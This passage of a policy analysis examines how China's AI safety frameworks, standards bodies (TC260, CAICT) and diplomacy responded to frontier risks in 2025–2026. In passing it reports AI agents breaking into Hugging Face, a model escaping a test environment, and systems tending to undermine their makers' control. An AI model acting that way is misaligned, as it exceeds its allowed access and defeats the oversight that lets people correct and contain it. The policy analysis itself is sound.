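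Two regular participants in these organisations' meetings thus hold senior posts in the group that will draft China's AI safety standards. However, neither man needed a private organisation to get his post, since Zhou runs a major state-funded laboratory and CAICT has been testing models since 2024. Their appointments also came too late to explain the first two frameworks.

The work they have begun is less ambitious than Zhou's speech. TC260's priorities for 2026 include grading the security of AI applications, agents, guardrails, companion chatbots and the protection of personal data. None is specifically about weapons or loss of control, though work on agents could lead to those subjects. TC260 also published a 90-page study of agents. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* describes the study as mainly about near-term problems such as data leaks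 and unauthorised use of tools. The study also includes measures for limiting an agent's autonomy and for intervening in the system.

The other vice-chairs come from a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, a national centre for evaluating information security, and CNCERT. Zhou will have to persuade these security bodies before any of the scientists' proposals becomes a standard.

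### Growth and content still come first

China's binding rules and everyday testing have changed much less than its frameworks. In 2025 the first national standards on AI security dealt with current harms and left out emerging frontier risks, as the drafts had. In July 2026, *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) described a state-led project on concerns such as data leaks and hallucinations (false statements that a model makes up).

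In a 58-page report of 24 November 2025, CAICT ranked risks by the severity of the harm, its likelihood and the maturity of the technology. It gave medium priority to leaks from customer-service and similar chatbots. It gave medium-to-low priority to loss of control over human-level AI, because it considered the harm very severe but unlikely in the near term. It recommended long-term monitoring and technical preparation.

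The ranking is reasonable if one accepts the likelihood estimate, but it weakens the claim that the dialogues changed official thinking. Four months earlier, Wei Kai and his CAICT colleague Hu Naying had signed a statement that some existing AI systems already showed the ability and tendency to undermine their makers' control. Either their view had not prevailed at CAICT, or they had signed something stronger than they would write at work.

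CAICT was more worried about hacking. In its tests of coding models, people without expertise obtained working attack code in 32.7 per cent of attempts. It added deception, loss of control and dangerous misuse to its safety benchmark in February 2026, less than three months after its report. The tests it announced for the first half of the year covered only some of the categories on the new list.

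Content rules may even get in the way of other safety work. In May 2026, Matt Sheehan argued on ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* that Chinese laboratories do far less testing for frontier risks than American ones, partly because they already must meet so many government requirements. American companies had few legal obligations and put more effort into voluntary tests.

The government has not adopted the experts' more demanding proposals. Zhou Hui of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences wants the State Council to have the legal power to suspend the development or deployment of particular high-risk AI systems. Two groups of legal scholars have included extreme risks in their proposals for an AI law. But the government seems in no hurry to pass a comprehensive law, and Zhou concedes that China's lawyers disagree about whether it needs one.

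### "Fearmongering"

On 14 September 2026, the foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, dismissed Dario Amodei's proposed slowdown as "fearmongering". TC260 released Framework 3.0 the same day.

The next day, a reporter asked Guo to explain his view and how China assessed the risk of AI-made biological weapons. In the reply published by Yicai, Guo said that the faster AI advances, the more promptly governments must improve measures against loss of control, and he cited the new framework. He also said a few countries or companies could not devise an effective solution by themselves. The published reply did not address the question about biological weapons.

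Guo's two answers are consistent if Beijing objected to the remedy and to who was proposing it. Lim (2026), in *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms*, argues that Beijing wants an equal role when countries set AI standards. That would explain why Guo insisted on the United Nations and why Xi called for cooperation on safety again in November, as Euronews reported in *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

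The episode is still evidence that the convening organisations have not persuaded Beijing that the most capable models are an urgent danger to everyone. If they had, one would expect Beijing to discuss a slowdown on its own terms, perhaps by making a counter-offer, but Guo offered a multilateral process instead. Some people in Chinese industry think the danger is mainly America's for now. Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to encounter the "type of risk" that American companies were debating. Thorbecke reports that Xu suggested Chinese developers might need to speed up.

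### Foreign rules, diplomacy and accidents

Copying from abroad explains part of the record. A Chinese vice minister attended the summit where China signed the Bletchley Declaration, ten months before TC260 published its first framework. He did not need organisations outside government to tell him that other countries were discussing catastrophic harm. But copying and convening overlap, because somebody has to translate foreign ideas and explain them to officials, as Concordia AI did when it began. Some of Framework 3.0 is clearly not copied from abroad. In it, TC260 criticises closed models for safety rules that outsiders struggle to audit, and accuses unnamed countries of using export controls to cut off supply chains.

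Diplomatic ambition is a strong explanation for the frameworks' international passages. The CAC presented the first framework as a way of implementing Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative, and TC260 uses the third to promote China's new World AI Cooperation Organization. Julian Gewirtz, who worked on China at the White House under President Biden, told ChinaTalk that Beijing at first gave American proposals for talks on AI safety "a cold shoulder". He said it changed its approach after realising that the world expected leadership from the two most powerful countries and that talking carried little risk. Diplomacy is a weaker explanation for the domestic work, because China could impress foreigners without putting a police research institute on a standards group or telling developers how to block a misbehaving agent.

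Incidents are the best explanation for the policy changes in 2026. OpenClaw, an agent that can control a user's whole computer, spread quickly through China early in the year. The industry ministry warned about it in February, as did CNCERT in mid-March. A week later the Ministry of State Security published a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual" for OpenClaw users. TC260 also announced its working group in March. Anthropic's Mythos followed in April, and in July OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. In August, Moonshot's Kimi K3 escaped a British test environment, which made it harder to treat such escapes as an American problem. Wang and TC260 both cited incidents of this kind as reasons for their warnings.

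The scientists' London statement of April 2026 warned that AI was making cyberattacks and biological misuse easier, and Wang named both areas that September. This is weak evidence that the statement influenced her, because Mythos was already in the news and she could easily have named them without it.

Another view is that China would have reached this point anyway. According to Sheehan, the Party governs new technology by first controlling its political content, then using it to upgrade the economy, and finally dealing with the side effects. It did this with the internet, and he dates the control phase for AI to 2021–2023. If he is right, some of the recent attention to safety is the usual third phase, and the conveners happened to be ready when it began.

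Preparation still matters, because officials who suddenly need a test, a draft or a competent chairman will use what exists. Shanghai AI Laboratory had tested models for self-replication and deception in 2025. The Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance had signed up 13 companies to commitments on agent safety by early February 2026, before most of the official warnings about OpenClaw. The incidents probably decided when the state acted, while the organisations had some effect on what was available to it.

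### Convergence, or a different debate?

Sheehan similarly said that Chinese thinking had changed "largely in response to the development of the technology", but also because groups inside China kept raising these issues and gained some traction with the leadership. In their *Carnegie* article on version 2.0, Sheehan and Scott Singer treat its new acknowledgement that people could misuse open-source models as part of the evidence of real concern. They found the proposed countermeasure unsatisfying, since it amounted to better assessment of how flaws spread from one model to others. People involved in the drafting told Sheehan that safety was on the agenda but that they did not yet know what they thought about it.

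Concordia AI is usually quicker to see progress. Its *AI Safety in China #17* credited the first framework with "substantial treatment of frontier AI risks", while Sheehan remembered the same document as "super high level" and very light on the subject. Sheehan's description is fairer, since the passage on loss of control was a short scenario about a possible future. But Concordia AI was right that the passage mattered, because TC260 expanded it in both later versions.

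The strongest doubts come from Lee, of the Special Competitive Studies Project. She accepts that some people in China work on frontier risk, including academics and staff at Shanghai AI Laboratory, but argues that they appear to have far less authority than the security and industrial bureaucracies. She roughly divides those bureaucracies into the state security ministry and the CAC, which are responsible for control, and the planning agency and the industry ministry, which push for speed. In her view, a Chinese developer worries less about a future capability threshold than about a politically sensitive answer that could endanger its business. She also questions whose control Xi means when he calls for human control of AI.

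Lee is right about who has the power. Since 2024 there have been many warnings but very little that would stop a company from releasing a dangerous model. Her distinction between the frontier-risk community and the security bureaucracy is weaker, as she partly acknowledges, because the CAC supervises TC260. Since March, Zhou has also chaired a group with officials from the security side. An agent that ignores its instructions and breaks into a power company is a problem for both sides, however each defines *anquan*.

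Other observers doubt that experts have much influence. Geopolitechs wrote in September 2025 that many academic discussions seemed to have limited influence on policymaking. In May 2026, its *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* found Chinese policy and industry people still mainly occupied with American chip restrictions, model registration, content compliance and copyright. Yaqiu Wang's *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate* (2026) attributes the quietness of that debate to "control, not consent". Where open disagreement is risky, it is hard to tell whether an expert who repeats an official phrase inspired it or is following it.

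Zhou's working group offers the best chance of seeing more clearly whether these organisations have changed policy. Concordia AI expected the group to revise TC260's January 2025 plan for national AI safety standards as one of its first tasks. A standard that required developers to stop at a measured level of dangerous capability would include the scientists' most distinctive proposal, and the chairman's laboratory has already written a version of it.
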